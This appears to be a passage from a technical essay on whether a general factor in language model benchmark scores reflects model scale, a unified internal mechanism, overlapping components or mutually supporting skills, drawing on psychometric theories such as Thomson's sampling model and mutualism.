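variance of each score = μ²[c²/4 + v(1 + c²)]

r = (c²/4 − v(1 + c²)) / (c²/4 + v(1 + c²)).

The correlation is higher when models differ more in their budgets and lower when they differ more in how they divide them. The next table uses *v* = 0.01, so the shares have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a typical model gives each task between 40% and 60% of its budget.

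| Variation in budget (*c*) | Correlation between tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.90 |

In every row, giving a circuit to one task takes it from the other, but the correlation across models is positive once *c* exceeds about 0.2. Real samples have a much higher *c*. If the budget is proportional to parameter count, the spread of model sizes in Ilić and Gignac's sample corresponds to a *c* of roughly 1.2 to 1.7, which gives a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation would be lower if the models were more specialised. With *c* = 1, for example, doubling the standard deviation of the shares to 0.2 reduces it from 0.85 to 0.52.

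In 1986 the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong applied the same reasoning to animals in what is now called the Y model. An animal has to divide its food between growth, reproduction and survival, so reproducing more can mean dying younger. According to *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, this trade-off shows up only when individuals vary more in how they allocate resources than in how much they acquire. An animal that finds plenty of food can both raise more young and live longer.

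Field data often show this pattern. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites two meta-analyses. In the first, studies of observed traits often found little or no sign of trade-offs. In the second, survival had a positive genetic correlation with other life-history traits. The article suggests that variation in acquired resources may be the explanation.

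*How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* also reports the criticism that the Y model is too restrictive because it assumes that allocation is independent of acquisition. The criticism applies to language models too. In the quantization model, a network's size determines which skills it learns, so a small network might devote most of its budget to grammar and a large one to rare facts. However, this dependence reverses the result only if it is strong. If the budget doubles, a task loses circuits only if its share falls by more than half.

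Among AI models of equal scale, the correlations between tasks are zero under the linear model but negative under the competition model if a fixed budget is divided entirely among the tested tasks. With two tasks the correlation is −1, but the effect is much weaker with more tasks. Twelve tasks with equal variances and a fixed total have an average correlation of −1/11, or about −0.09, which would be hard to detect in a small sample.

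### Whether skills are discrete

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete. In the artificial problem, losses fall into two groups because a network has either solved a subtask or not, but losses on real text do not form two groups. The gradual improvement on most tokens could mean that each token draws on many discrete skills, or equally that networks improve smoothly and have no discrete skills. The sudden drops in loss on some tokens could be noise, because there was only one training run at each size.

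Other theories derive scaling laws without assuming discrete skills. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu starts from the observation that language models represent far more features than their layers have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Widening the network reduces this interference and therefore part of the loss. Adding layers reduces another part, mainly by averaging out errors. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* presents a theory that covers both the gradual approximation of a smooth function and the learning of discrete subtasks one after another.

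Scale can explain the general factor whichever theory is right, whether scores rise smoothly or in steps. The theories differ on how scale works. In Yizhou Liu's theory, a wider network represents all its features with less interference, rather than just containing more circuits. This could help every task at once, even if no component works on all of them.

### Whether skills are independent

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so learning one neither helps nor harms another. *Physics of Skill Learning* examines what happens when a network has too few parameters to keep skills independent. In its Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and the network's level at that skill is the distance training has moved it in that direction. If skills outnumber parameters, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so moving along one also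 moves the network forwards or backwards on others. Liu and colleagues simulated 10 parameters with up to 100 skills. The network could not learn all the skills and became worse than random guessing on some.

Circuits in a crowded network may therefore not be fully separate. Overlaps between random directions are negative as often as positive, so they would not by themselves make all tests correlate positively. They also shrink as networks grow, from a typical size of about 0.32 in 10 dimensions to 0.03 in 1,000. Greater scale would therefore reduce interference for most skills at once, which is another way for it to act as a common cause.

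Interference may also explain some of the benefit of scale. If a skill's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (α = 0), the quantization model predicts a parameter exponent of zero. The Geometry model predicts about 0.34, which matches the exponent DeepMind measured in the Chinchilla models.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a modular version, in which each skill depended on a single parameter instead of all of them. Late in training, the modular version had a lower loss than the ordinary one if there were far fewer parameters than skills. So in this simulation, scale could help without skills being spread over the whole network.

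### When some skills are prerequisites of others

Some skills build on others, and if two tasks share a prerequisite, the sets of skills they use overlap. Liu and colleagues showed how one skill can build on others by training a network on three tasks, each of which was to tell whether the sum of a set of bits was odd or even. The first task used two bits, the second used two other bits, and the third used all four, so the network could solve the third by combining its answers to the first two. It began to make progress on the third task just after it had mastered the others. When they replaced the third task with one on four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it.

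Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build prerequisites into the theory. They give each skill a demand *p*, the share of examples that require it, and a conditional complexity κ, which measures how hard the skill is to learn given the skills the network already has. The network next learns the skill with the highest *p*/κ among those whose prerequisites are in place. A skill needed in one of every 5 examples has the same priority as a skill needed in one of every 500 if the first is 100 times as hard to learn.

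The parameter exponent is α when every skill needs the same number of parameters. If that number instead grows with the skill's rank k as k^δ, the exponent falls to α/(1 + δ), so each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, but the skills can still be separate.

In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private component with one shared with other tasks. On one of these tasks, loss first fell to a plateau when the network learned the private component, then fell sharply when it learned the shared one. If some networks had learned the shared component and others had not, their scores would differ on many tasks at once, which would add to the correlation that comes from scale.

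Whether a network relies on prerequisites depends on its training data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks, one simple and one composite, in which the simple task could serve as a building block for the composite one. The networks learned the simple task first when the composite task was 1.1 times as frequent, but mostly learned the composite task first, apparently by a direct shortcut, when it was five times as frequent. Two models could therefore do equally well on the same two tests even though only one used a shared component.

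These experiments used artificial tasks. Minniti and colleagues also studied a small Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that converted digits into English number names. It also tended to learn rarer skills later. The team has not yet tested the theory on a large language model or on ordinary text.

A skill that many tasks require need not contribute much to the general factor. If the skill is easy, such as recognising where a sentence ends, networks learn it early, so even the weakest models in a sample would have it and it would not contribute to the factor. A widely useful skill that is very hard to learn would contribute more, because networks would learn it late and only some models in the sample would have it. Those models would score higher on many tests.

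## The case for one mechanism inside each model

A unified mechanism would produce a general factor if every test required the same difficult skill and even the strongest models had only partly mastered it. Models that were better at this skill would then do better on every test. This idea has a long history in psychology. For language models, its best support is the close relationship between training loss and benchmark scores.

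### General intelligence and common efficiency

Spearman imagined *g* as mental energy that drives many specialised engines. Arthur Jensen, a later defender of *g*, linked it to the speed and efficiency of the brain. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) describes this tradition as treating general ability as an attribute inside each person. On this view, people with more of it do better on every test. The theory is appealing because one property explains why people with large vocabularies also tend to be good at visual puzzles.

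Schmank and colleagues, who favour a rival theory, raise two objections. First, a general factor follows mathematically whenever all the tests correlate positively, so finding one adds no evidence for a general ability. Second, after more than a century, psychologists have not identified what *g* consists of. The second objection is weaker for language models, because they are only a few years old and researchers can inspect and change every parameter.

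Ilić and Gignac cautiously apply the traditional reading to language models, suggesting that the models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems. Their most concrete argument concerns mathematics. A set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics had the largest loading on their general factor, and arithmetic tests are among the strongest indicators of *g* in people. Language models often lose precision in calculations and carry errors from one step to the next. Ilić and Gignac reason that a model that can correct its errors and handle symbols reliably should do better at arithmetic and many other tasks.

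The loading is weak support for this argument because it depends on how they modelled the other tests. Their second factor absorbs part of what the knowledge and reading tests have in common, which lowers those tests' loadings on the general factor. In the raw correlations, health knowledge is more closely related to the other eleven tests than mathematics is, with an average correlation of 0.83 against 0.76.

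Ilić and Gignac also doubt whether the factor reflects intelligence. Gignac has defined artificial intelligence in terms of novel tasks, but a model may do well on a benchmark because it learned from similar material. Its score would then reflect achievement, as a school examination score does. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman made a similar point about Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed giving such machines new intelligence tests written by experts. In the easier version, engineers could add data and algorithms to suit the test, while in the harder one the machine could use only what it already had.

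Ilić and Gignac think that current language models partly meet the harder standard, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But the models still generalise unreliably and make mistakes that most people would avoid. The two researchers therefore named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it measures intelligence or achievement. The distinction matters for the question of mechanism because one would also expect broad achievement from a model with many separate circuits, each learned from a different part of the training text.

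### What would count as a unified mechanism

"Efficiency" could mean a single process that works on every task, or a property that many separate processes share. If wider networks do better because their features interfere less, as in Yizhou Liu's theory, then their efficiency is a shared property and not a single mechanism.

A process is a unified mechanism for a given set of tests if it meets three conditions:

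- It operates whenever the model works on any of the tests.
- It does substantive work, meaning that it helps to determine which answer is right.
- If it improved and the rest of the model stayed the same, scores on all the tests would rise.

The embedding layer, the first stage of a language model, meets only the first condition. It turns each token into a list of numbers that later layers can process. Without it the model would fail every test, but it does little to determine the right answer. If the embedding layers of most models are good enough, improving them further would hardly change the scores. Similarly, a power cut would close every bakery and dental practice in a town, but differences in electricity supply do not explain why some towns have more of both. So if all scores collapse when researchers remove a component, that component is not necessarily a unified mechanism.

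The training algorithm is ruled out as the mechanism for a different reason. It is general, since a model can learn history from history books and programming from code by the same procedure, but it stops running before anyone tests the model. Like the amount of data, it is part of how the model was made, and it can produce either one general process or thousands of narrow ones.

A unified mechanism could be spread across many layers and could serve some tasks but not others. For example, a process for checking intermediate steps might be a unified mechanism for a set of reasoning tests even if it didn't help with a quiz on capital cities.

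### Why correlations cannot separate the two accounts

The linear model of a unified mechanism, introduced earlier, has two equations:

*m* = c*s* + *u*

score_j = a_j + d_j*m* + e_j.

Here *m* is the quality of the mechanism, *s* is the logarithm of scale, and *u* stands for everything else that affects the mechanism. The coefficient d_j is the number of points that test *j* gains when *m* rises by one unit. Let *s* have standard deviation σ, *u* standard deviation ω and e_j standard deviation τ_j, and let *s*, *u* and all the e_j be independent of one another. The variance of *m* is then

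V = c²σ² + ω².

Two tests have only *m* in common, so their covariance is d_i d_j V. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

r_ij = κ_i κ_j, where κ_j = d_j√V / √(d_j²V + τ_j²).

This is the same product rule as in the common-cause model, where scale acts on each test directly with slope b_j, except that d_j√V replaces b_jσ. We can therefore convert any mechanism model into a common-cause model with the same variances and covariances by setting b_j = d_j√V/σ. We can also convert any common-cause model into an equivalent mechanism model by setting c = 1, ω = 0 and d_j = b_j. The two models can produce exactly the same correlation matrices, so we cannot use those correlations to tell them apart, however large the sample.

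Measuring scale helps less than one might hope. Among models of equal scale, the covariance between two tests in the mechanism model is d_i d_jω², which is zero if *u* does not vary, just as in the common-cause model. If *u* does vary, some correlation remains, but a second common cause such as the quality of the training data could produce it too. Calling that cause *t*, we can write

score_j = a_j + b_j*s* + f_j*t* + e_j.

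If *t* has the same standard deviation as *u*, and we set b_j = d_jc and f_j = d_j, this equation matches the mechanism model exactly, before and after we hold scale fixed.

Suppose that, in the earlier worked example with σ = 0.8, data quality or some other influence on a mechanism adds variation with a standard deviation of 6 points to the scores on every test.

| Account | Correlation between any two tests | Correlation among models of equal scale |
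|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits, affected by scale | 0.59 | 0 |
| Unified mechanism, affected by scale | 0.59 | 0 |
| Separate circuits, affected by scale and data quality | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Unified mechanism, affected by scale and another influence | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Causes that act through a single mechanism, *m*, must all raise the test scores in the same proportions, whereas two separate common causes can raise them in different proportions. Researchers could check whether the proportions match if they had measured several inputs to training.

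The problem also arises outside language models. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes several cases in which very different explanations fit the same scores. In one case, a statistical model with *p* distinct types of people produces the same means, variances and covariances as a model with *p* − 1 continuous factors. A single general factor could therefore come from a population with two types of language model, weak and strong, and no differences of degree within each type. In another, a researcher treated the outcomes of people's coin tosses as answers to test questions. The results fitted a standard one-variable test model perfectly, although no ability was involved.

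### Training loss as an apparent mediator

If models contain a unified mechanism, something measurable might track its quality more closely than parameter count does. The obvious candidate is training loss.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with essentially the same design. They compared each model's loss with its scores on twelve tests, six in each language, including trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. For the main experiment, they saved copies of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, at regular intervals during training. On each test, the copies of all three models fell on the same curve of score against loss. A small model trained for longer scored about the same as a larger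 model trained for less time when their losses were equal.

The correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.83 to −0.99. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and their final results mostly fell on common curves too, but these models scored little better than chance on four of the tests.

Perhaps the most suggestive evidence for a single mechanism comes from those same four tests: MMLU, a similar Chinese examination, the GSM8K arithmetic problems and a Chinese translation of those problems. In the main experiment, scores on all four stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Someone who believes in a single mechanism could interpret that loss as the point at which it starts to work.

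The four tests represent only two kinds of task, each in two languages, so the coincidence is less striking than it sounds. Du and colleagues suspect that these tests started to improve late because they were harder than the other eight. If scale adds separate skills in order of usefulness, tests of similar difficulty would also start to improve at about the same loss.

Later work extends the pattern to other ways of training. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, on repeated passes over the same text, and on text supplemented with paraphrases. Average benchmark performance followed the same curve against loss on held-out text, whichever method they used. They call this loss a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once we know it, the model's size and training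 method do not improve our prediction. This is as we would expect if loss mediated the effect of scale on scores. However, the models were small and trained on a single collection of text, and an average over several benchmarks can hide differences between those benchmarks.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, studied a more varied group of 31 public models from many organisations. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by assigning short codes to likely words. The number of bits it needs per character is its loss in another unit. In each of three areas (knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics), this number correlated with average benchmark scores at about −0.95. Huang and colleagues see this as support for the old idea that better compression indicates greater intelligence, although by intelligence they mean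 only average benchmark performance.

### Why loss need not measure a process

We would expect these findings if loss tracked the quality of a unified mechanism, but loss is a total that can summarise thousands of separate skills without itself being a process inside the model. Huang and colleagues' measure adds up the code lengths of all the tokens in a text and divides by the number of characters. Du and colleagues likewise note that training loss averages over all documents, some of which have higher losses than others.

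The next table illustrates this with the quantization model. It adds the loss, with α = 0.4, to the earlier example of two tests with no skill in common.

| Skills learned | Loss above the floor (first row = 100) | Arithmetic score | History score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 60 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 80 | 80 |

Loss predicts both scores perfectly here. It also screens off scale, because a network with 1,000 skills has the same loss and the same scores whether parameters or data limited it to that number. Loss is therefore a sufficient statistic even in a model where every circuit is separate. The total takings of all the businesses in a town might likewise predict the numbers of bakeries and dentists better than population does, without being a mechanism that produces either.

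The perfect prediction depends on all networks learning the same skills in the same order. If different training text led them to learn different skills, two networks could have equal losses and unequal scores. Huang and colleagues allowed for something like this by measuring compression on web pages for knowledge, Python code for programming and research papers for mathematics, because a model that compresses one kind of text well may not compress another well. Each of their three correlations of −0.95 therefore uses a different loss.

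*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training text. It used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to plot loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to nine tests. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the size of the model hardly moved it, and replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design, also made little difference. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas, 2024) had earlier found similarly smooth curves for a variety of training texts, some entirely code and others with no code. The relationship is therefore regular for each kind of text but differs between kinds.

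These results could still support a unified mechanism. If two very different designs end up on the same curve, they may have developed similar internal processes, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise the possibility that current designs converge on similar solutions when they learn from the same data. But those solutions could equally be similar collections of separate skills, since both designs can learn the same things from the same text.

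Loss can also mislead when the training text is the same:

- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a model with one billion parameters that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The version with the lowest loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse after further training on reasoning tasks than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706.
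- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a shallow, wide model with a deep, narrow one after training on the same 250 billion tokens. The shallow model had a clearly lower loss but slightly worse scores.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found in existing data that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. This is weaker evidence against loss as a mediator, because scores could follow a single curve rather than a straight line. The two direct comparisons show that loss does not account for the whole effect of training on scores. They do not rule out a unified mechanism, since loss could be an imperfect measure of how well that mechanism works. Perhaps extra depth improves a general reasoning process that matters more for tests than for predicting ordinary text. To test that idea, researchers would have to find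 the process inside the models.

### From differences between individuals to processes within one

Suppose we could show that a single variable other than scale caused the differences between models. Psychologists have long debated whether such a finding reveals anything about the inside of an individual. Borsboom and colleagues think it is defensible to claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores, but they argue that it does not follow that one person's intelligence causes that person's answers.

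A factor analysis of many people's test scores assigns each person a fixed position on the factor. It contains no variation within a person, so it can't show what would happen if some part of that person's mind changed. For example, "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower on an IQ test" sounds like a claim about a process in Einstein's mind, but the analysis supports only the claim that a less intelligent person in his place would have scored lower.

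Height is different, because making one person taller has the same effect as swapping that person for someone taller. Einstein in platform shoes could have reached a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Borsboom and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this equivalence for intelligence, and that even a thousand replications of the usual factor analysis would not show it.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar framed the problem as one of ergodicity, an idea from physics. A process is ergodic if the statistics of one individual over time match those of many individuals at one time. This requires every individual to follow the same process, with statistics that do not change over time. *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* concludes that, except in the rare cases that meet such conditions, analyses of differences between people provide no information about the individual.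 Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, add that human abilities almost certainly do not meet them, because people differ too much and change as they learn. For example, verbal and quantitative ability might rise and fall together in one person but separately in another.

Molenaar and colleagues also ran simulations in which each person's scores followed a different factor model over time, with one factor for one person, two for another, and so on. Borsboom and colleagues cite this line of work as showing that a model can fit a population without fitting most of the individuals in it.

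Test scores can correlate across language models without correlating within any one model. To learn whether a factor model holds for one person, psychologists would need to give that person the same tests many times and erase the memory of each attempt. Researchers can do this with a language model by starting it afresh each time. Its answers would vary only through random sampling, and luck on a history question would be unrelated to luck on an arithmetic question. The correlation between tests across repeated runs would therefore be about zero, even if the same tests correlated at 0.73 across models.

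We could instead follow one model through training. Scores on most tests would rise together, as Du and colleagues found, and a factor analysis over time would find a strong general factor. But the amount of training is also a common cause, so this factor would be as ambiguous as the one across models.

### When a general factor would be evidence for a mechanism

The objection from psychology shows that a general factor does not imply a mechanism, but the factor might still be evidence for one. There is some disagreement even about the logical point. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued that anything that acts as a cause across a population must also act as one inside some of its members. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, replied that a position on a factor is purely relative. If John is one standard deviation above average, making everyone else more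 intelligent can bring his score on the factor down to average without changing anything inside him.

A language model's factor score also only gives its position in a population. A model that scored well above the average in 2023 would score far below the average of models released in 2026, even if its parameters had not changed. Scale is more like height, because it doesn't depend on the other models. Developers can also train the same design at a larger size and measure how its scores change, which provides direct evidence that scale affects individual models.

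Borsboom does not recommend the purely relative reading, however, and doubts that it can support how psychologists use factors in practice. For instance, searching for the neural basis of personality makes little sense unless personality is something within people. Most researchers who find a strong factor will reasonably want to know what produces it, and a shared process is one candidate.

How strongly a general factor supports a single mechanism inside each model depends on which other causes the study has excluded. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a strong factor had a 90% chance of appearing if models contained a unified mechanism and an 85% chance if scale merely strengthened separate circuits. Finding the factor would then multiply the odds in favour of a mechanism by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Suppose instead that all the models in a sample had the same scale, data and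 training method, and that a strong factor had an 80% chance of appearing with a unified mechanism and a 10% chance without one. Finding it would then multiply the odds by eight.

A study of the second kind would still need something to make the models differ, such as different random starting values for training. It would also have to rule out causes that are hard to measure, including data quality and tuning for particular benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac had only parameter counts, and their sample mixed models with different training data and methods. The strong factor they found is compatible with a common efficiency, but it is only weak evidence for that explanation over separate circuits that improve together.

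## Explanations from overlapping components and from skills that support each other

Psychologists have also proposed explanations of the human general factor that fall between a single mechanism serving every task and fully separate circuits that share only their dependence on scale. Tests might draw on overlapping sets of small components, some of which act as bottlenecks, or skills might start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. Either process can produce a general factor without differences in scale, but can also operate alongside them.

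### Sampling from many small elements

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that correlations like Spearman's do not require a general factor. Throw 20 dice and note the total, then leave ten on the table, rethrow the other ten and note the new total. Over many repetitions the two totals correlate at 0.5, because they have half their dice in common. If two tests use n_j and n_k independent elements of equal variance, and share *l* of them, their correlation is

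r = l / √(n_j n_k).

Thomson built ten imaginary tests from 145 dice, each representing one element of ability. 109 of the dice counted towards a single test and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and the scores passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson calculated that distinguishing this arrangement from one with a real general factor would take more than a thousand boys. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because the mathematics did not settle the question.

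Thomson had chosen that arrangement deliberately, but he later argued that random overlap would give the same pattern. Suppose the mind contains *N* elements and test *j* uses each of them with probability p_j. The test then uses about p_j*N* elements and shares about p_jp_k*N* of them with test *k*. As Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, shows, the expected correlation is

r_jk = p_jp_kN / √(p_jN × p_kN) = √(p_jp_k).

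If each test uses half the elements, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. With twelve such tests, only about one element in 4,096 would be used by all of them. The formula has the product form of a one-factor model, with √p_j as the loading of test *j*, so the tetrad differences are zero.

*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes a larger simulation, with eleven tests, 2,766 independent abilities and 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor fitted the scores well and accounted for 48% of the total variance, although only three abilities contributed to all eleven tests. Over a thousand repetitions, the factor accounted for an average of 29% of the variance.

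For language models, the elements would be circuits. For sampling alone to produce the mean correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data, each test would have to use about 73% of the circuits. That is a lot of overlap for subjects as different as arithmetic and European history, though even then all twelve tests would share only about 2% of the circuits.

Sampling theory and the scale argument explain correlations between tests in nearly opposite ways. In Thomson's theory, elements vary independently from person to person, so two tests correlate only if they share some of them. The scale argument holds that circuits vary together, which means tests can correlate without sharing any. Under sampling theory, two tests that share half their elements correlate at 0.5 whether each uses ten or ten thousand, while the correlation due to scale rises as each test aggregates more circuits.

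The overlapping-components explanation can also be combined with model scale. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived Thomson's theory, whose elements had come to be called bonds. In their version, people with more bonds have greater mental capacity. Scale fits easily into this version because a larger network has room for more circuits.

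Suppose scale accounts for a share *R* of the variance in every score. The rest comes from independent variation in the elements, and any two tests share a fraction *q* of their elements. The correlation between the tests is then

r = R + (1 − R)q.

In the earlier worked example, scale alone gave a correlation of 0.59. If the tests also share half their elements, the correlation rises to 0.80. Among models of equal scale, *R* is zero and the correlation equals *q*, which is 0.5 here.

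### Objections to sampling theory

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, review three objections that Jensen and another psychologist, Hans Eysenck, raised against sampling as a theory of human intelligence:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should draw on few elements.
- Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while obviously related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly.
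- Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the loss of shared elements should impair many.

Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that the evidence behind these objections is robust. They also think some overlap is inevitable, because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing.

Tredoux objects that Thomson's theory assumes what it sets out to explain. A shared element produces a correlation only if it contributes to several tests, so Thomson's bonds are general ability divided into parts. The proportion p_j, which Thomson called the "richness" of a test, is the same quantity as the squared loading. The objection is algebraically correct, and *Measuring mental capacity* also concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable.

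The two explanations still describe minds that work differently. Improving one of thousands of components would barely change any score, while improving a single shared mechanism would raise them all. Psychologists cannot easily test this in people, but researchers can alter parts of a language model.

Scores alone may also be enough to distinguish the models. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that if one factor determines the expected scores on twelve tests, those scores must lie along a line in twelve-dimensional space. Thomson's model, with more elements than tests, does not require this. Checking for this line would require very precise scores. Even with a general factor, a stable, separate skill for each test would also move the expected scores off the line.

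A simpler problem with random sampling, which *g, a Statistical Myth* acknowledges, is that it produces scores that fit a single factor too well. Scores on real intelligence tests usually don't fit a strict one-factor model, and neither did scores on the twelve benchmarks in Ilić and Gignac's study. The obvious fix is to let similar tests share more elements than they would under random sampling. For example, two mathematics tests probably rely on many of the same circuits.

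### Bottlenecks that many tests share

Process overlap theory specifies which elements tests are likely to share. Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, distinguish specific processes, such as those for words or spatial patterns, from executive processes, which keep attention on a goal and screen out distractions. A vocabulary test and a visual puzzle use different specific processes but may need some of the same executive ones. Kovacs and Conway stress that there are several executive processes and that no single process is needed for every test.

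Suppose, for example, that test A uses processes 1 and 2, test B uses 2 and 3, and test C uses 3 and 1. If the processes are independent and have equal variance, and each score is the sum of two of them, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A one-factor model fits perfectly, with a loading of 0.71 for each test, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

That example adds processes together, as Thomson did, but in process overlap theory a weak executive process limits performance however good the others are. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give the formal version. For a question that needs executive and verbal processes,

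P(correct) = P_executive × P_verbal,

where each factor is an S-shaped function of the person's abilities on the processes of that kind. One verbal process can make up for another, but verbal skill cannot make up for a lapse of attention. Someone with P_executive = 0.5 and P_verbal = 0.9 answers 45% of such questions correctly. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 50%, while raising P_executive to 0.9 would bring it to 81%.

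The theory can explain why mental tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability. These people rarely fail at the executive stage, so their scores mostly reflect specific skills, which vary more independently.

The same could happen in language models. A process for keeping track of a long problem, or for catching early mistakes, might limit performance on many tests without being needed for all of them. Ilić and Gignac's suggestion about error correction could describe such a bottleneck just as well as a unified mechanism.

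In the following invented example, two tests require different specific skills but share one bottleneck. Each specific skill has an average success rate of 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the skills are independent of each other and of the bottleneck.

| Models | Success at the bottleneck, mean and standard deviation | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50%, 15 points | 0.80 |
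| Large | 95%, 3 points | 0.05 |
| Equal numbers of both | | 0.84 |

If scale widens the bottleneck, the general factor should be weaker among large models than among small ones. But a weaker factor among the best models would not be strong evidence for this theory, because scores near the maximum leave little variation to correlate and the best models may also differ less in scale.

One of the two main weaknesses of process overlap theory as a theory of human intelligence is that it treats the executive system as a black box, as Conway and colleagues admit. They deliberately left the processes unspecified because researchers disagree about which executive processes exist and how to measure them.

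The other weakness is empirical. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations*, analysed data on 228 adults who took tests of reasoning, clerical speed and memory. The participants also did tasks that measured sustained attention, selective attention and the speed of simple decisions. If different executive processes link different pairs of tests, each measure should explain a part of the correlations between the tests that the others do not. Instead, all three explained the same part, as one might expect if they reflected a single underlying influence. Troche and colleagues note that other executive processes might still behave as the theory predicts.

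### Skills that help each other grow

In the mutualism model, skills become correlated because they support one another during development. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed it in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowing the mathematics from ecology. If some lakes are better than others on every measure, from water quality to the number of species, the parts of each ecosystem may be sustaining one another, and a biologist need not assume a hidden "lake factor". In people, a larger vocabulary can help with reasoning, and better reasoning can help someone work out what new words mean.

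Let x_i be a person's level on skill *i*, a_i its growth rate and K_i the limit it would reach on its own. The coupling M_ij is the support that skill *i* receives from skill *j*. Growth follows the equation

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i/K_i,

where the sum runs over all the other skills. The first term describes S-shaped growth towards K_i. The second adds growth in proportion to the levels of the supporting skills. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, and dividing that condition by a_i x_i/K_i gives

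x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j.

Each skill ends up at its own limit plus the support it receives. In matrix form, with **I** as the identity matrix, the equilibrium is

**x** = (**I** − **M**)⁻¹**K**.

For two skills that support each other with coupling *w*, this gives x₁ = (K₁ + wK₂)/(1 − w²), and the same with the subscripts exchanged for x₂. If the limits are independent and have equal variance, the covariance of the two skills is proportional to 2w and the variance of each to 1 + w², so

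r = 2w / (1 + w²).

With w = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55. If only the first skill supports the second, it falls to 0.29.

Weaker coupling is enough to produce a general factor when there are more skills. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills, independent limits and a coupling of 0.05 between every pair. The correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. The pattern persisted when the couplings varied and about 5% of them were negative. With couplings of 0.08 within groups of skills and 0.02 between groups, the simulation produced four narrower factors as well as a general one, much like real test scores.

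In another simulation, every coupling was zero and the limits correlated at 0.5. The results looked almost the same. In this model, correlated limits represent the scale argument, in which scale raises the limits of all skills at once.

### Coupling during training

In a language model, coupling would mean that learning one skill speeds up learning another. A simple one-way example is Liu and colleagues' small network, which learned a four-bit task sooner after mastering the task's two halves. In the mutualism equation, coupling also raises the final level of a skill. Even without that effect, a skill that develops sooner will probably be stronger in the finished model, because developers usually stop training while the model could still improve. Faster learning alone would not matter if every model trained until it could improve no further.

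Two skills can be coupled without sharing components in the finished model. Short-term memory, for example, may be essential while a person learns a skill but unnecessary once the skill is automatic. Van der Maas and colleagues use this example to explain why brain damage can impair one ability and spare another that correlates with it across people. Likewise, arithmetic circuits might help a network develop programming circuits during training, and a researcher could later damage the arithmetic circuits without affecting programming. The circuits would be separate in the sense defined earlier, but scale would not be the only reason the two skills correlate.

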